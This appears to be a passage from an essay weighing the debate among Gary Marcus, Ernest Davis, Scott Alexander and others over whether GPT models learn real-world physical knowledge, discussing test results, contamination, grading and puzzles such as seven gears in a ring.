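In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied within a day or so that OpenAI had fixed the examples but not the fault behind them. He argued that the newer models had learned more and longer sequences of words but still had no "cognitive models of the world", so he and Davis could make them fail as easily as before.

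Alexander's method was also flawed because he tested only prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could find improvement but not decline. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, therefore reran all 80 examples. The success rate rose from 45% in 2020 to 50%, but some answers got worse. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six at first, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in the rerun.

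Alexander's result is more consistent with this account than it seems. If GPT-3 had an even chance on each of six prompts, it would get at least four right 34% of the time. The rise from 45% to 50% is also too small to interpret, since a set of this size could show a five-point change by chance or just as easily fail to show a real improvement.

The grading was also strict. In one prompt, someone wants to post a china plate eight inches across but has only a box measuring five by five by two inches. GPT-3's answer was to find a bigger box, which Davis and Marcus marked as a success. When a circular piece of fabric of the same size replaced the plate, GPT-3's answer was to fold it in half, roll it into a tube, or cut it into a square. They were right to mark this as a failure, because the cloth is still eight inches long after one fold and fits only after a second.

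But GPT-3 did suggest folding the cloth rather than the plate. It had learned that cloth bends and plates don't, or at least that "fabric" goes with "fold". Its answer didn't account for the size of the folded cloth, which no association between two words supplies.

Marcus then offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, causal and other reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them full access to GPT-4. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many. The two men therefore largely agreed that particular mistakes would disappear and that determined critics would find new ones.

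The bet would also have been nearly impossible for Marcus to lose. Suppose a model gets only 1% of everyday questions wrong, and a tester tries 300 in a day. The chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and on average the tester will find three. A careful adult might do no better. To learn anything from the exercise, one would need to know how many questions the testers tried and how people did on the same ones.

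### What a corrected mistake shows

The LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4, released in March 2023, correctly answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post. At least four things could explain this. GPT-4 may have learned more about objects from text, or the published examples may have been in its training data. Its training on images may also have helped, as may its ability to write out its reasoning before answering, which later models do at much greater length.

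| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Published example in the training data | One model, on the published question and on new ones of equal difficulty |
| Training on images | One model with and without added vision, on new questions |
| Longer reasoning | One model with its reasoning switched on and off, on new questions |
| Wider object knowledge from text | An older and a newer text-only model, both answering immediately, on new questions |

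GPT-4's success on the 15 prompts doesn't show which of these causes was responsible. The commenters under the post argued mostly about contamination, and one suspected OpenAI of deliberately training GPT-4 on Marcus's questions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), on a statistics blog, had already raised the same possibility about GPT-3 mistakes that the economist Gary Smith had published.

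Another commenter pointed out that the web pages quoting Marcus's prompts also quote GPT-3's bad continuations, so a model that copied those pages should say that the person who drank grape juice is dead. This is a good argument against pure copying, but a model trained on the MIT Technology Review article could still have learned the answers from the critics. The article had printed the correct solutions next to the mistakes, including tipping the table on its side and taking off its legs.

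Someone else in the same discussion reworded "a couple of examples" and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Rewording questions is the right kind of test, but two or so are too few to settle anything. Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. He was right that this made the evidence much harder to use.

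The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is more informative because the dates rule out most alternative explanations. GPT-3's training text came from before 2020, and Marcus's article appeared in January 2020, though he had posted about the problem on Twitter the previous October. Both models were text-only, and neither had been trained to reason at length. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, another LessWrong post, reports that GPT-3 handled Marcus's GPT-2 questions well. The prompt introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking as someone who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. One question used two plates of cookies instead of Marcus's four, so repeating a published answer would not have helped.

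So images and long reasoning can't explain that improvement, and contamination is unlikely to. The Hawking prompt still might, because Marcus had asked GPT-2 to continue a piece of text, which left it free to continue with a joke. To test this, we would need GPT-2's answers to the same questions in Hawking's voice. If GPT-2 still failed, the improvement would have come from what GPT-3 had learned from text, though counting cookies on plates takes very little knowledge of cookies.

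Longer reasoning may well explain more recent improvements. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025), Benjamin Todd argues that reasoning models do much better on such tasks because they can check their own work, and that they are still language models underneath. But writing out steps doesn't help a model that starts from a bad assumption. In 2022 Davis gave GPT-3 a prompt which said that Sally's cow had died the day before, asked when it would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step." GPT-3's answer allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow, and concluded that the cow would be alive again in nine months. Davis's *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) presents a series of answers to such prompts, some of them acceptable, and he admitted that his selection somewhat favoured failures.

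An examiner could compare a model's answers with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lets a model combine facts it already has, so it should help with whether a sealed ten-litre canister floats with ten bricks on top, but much less with what one brick weighs. If reasoning improves only the canister answer, the model already had the brick's weight and needed reasoning to use it. If the weight is wrong in both conditions, better arithmetic won't correct the canister answer.

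### Seven gears in a ring

LeCun himself supplied a good example of a fresh variant. In puzzle books, gears usually stand in a row and each turns in the opposite direction to its neighbours, so if the third of seven turns clockwise, the seventh does too. In March 2023 he posted a version in which seven gears stand in a circle, each meshing with the gears on both sides, and asked which way the seventh would turn if someone turned the third clockwise.

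None of the gears can turn. Neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, but in a ring with an odd number of gears, two neighbours would have to turn the same way, so the ring jams. A model that relied on the familiar puzzle about gears in a row might answer "clockwise", so this question is a much better test than the one about the pushed table.

One user got the correct answer from GPT-4 after adding to the prompt that the question came from Yann LeCun, who was very doubtful about AIs like it. The added sentence contains no information about gears, but it hints that the question is a trick. A fair test would add the same sentence to a question about six gears in a ring, which turn freely. A model responding only to the hint would say that those gears jam too.

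### What would count against each side

LeCun's doubts now extend beyond text puzzles. In a 2024 conversation excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he asks why no machine can learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or clear a table and fill a dishwasher like a ten-year-old. These are fair questions about robots, but like Harnad's robot test, they don't show which facts a text-only model has learned. His 2022 claim was about facts and, to its credit, would be easy to refute if false. A text-only model that reliably and correctly answers new questions like the one about the hanging brick would count against it, even if robots still couldn't do these chores.

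The same observation would not be enough for Marcus. In Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he says that language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns". He also wrote that he could retire if language models, on their own, stopped being weak at understanding the physical and psychological world. He excluded systems that combine a language model with symbolic programs, so he could credit the program when a chatbot writes and runs code to work out its answer. His position would be hard to reconcile with a model that used no such tools and made no more mistakes than adults on hundreds of new physical questions. The model could have been trained on pictures, since Marcus never thought that their absence was the problem.

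On his website, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that each larger GPT will avoid the blunders of the one before. He adds that even if it did, this would not show that human language works like a GPT or that GPTs are approaching general intelligence. Both points seem right, but the object-knowledge account doesn't require human language to work like a GPT or GPTs to approach general intelligence. A model could learn that bricks crush paper cups even if it learned this very differently from a child and was very bad at running a company.

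Among the optimists, Gwern listed doubts that would show he was wrong if they were borne out. Prediction might stop improving with scale, or keep improving while models learned only more surface detail. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander put a 66% chance on a language model making few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems before 2030, for example by beating a ten-year-old. He was close to 50–50 on whether scaling alone turns shallow pattern-matching into a model of the world.

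His forecast allows training on images, so even a clear success would not settle the question about text. It does include a human comparison, which Marcus's bet did not. Alexander had already put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, but she was only one child. A proper version would need a class of ten-year-olds, some of whom would probably say that the hanging brick moves, and questions written after the model's training had ended.
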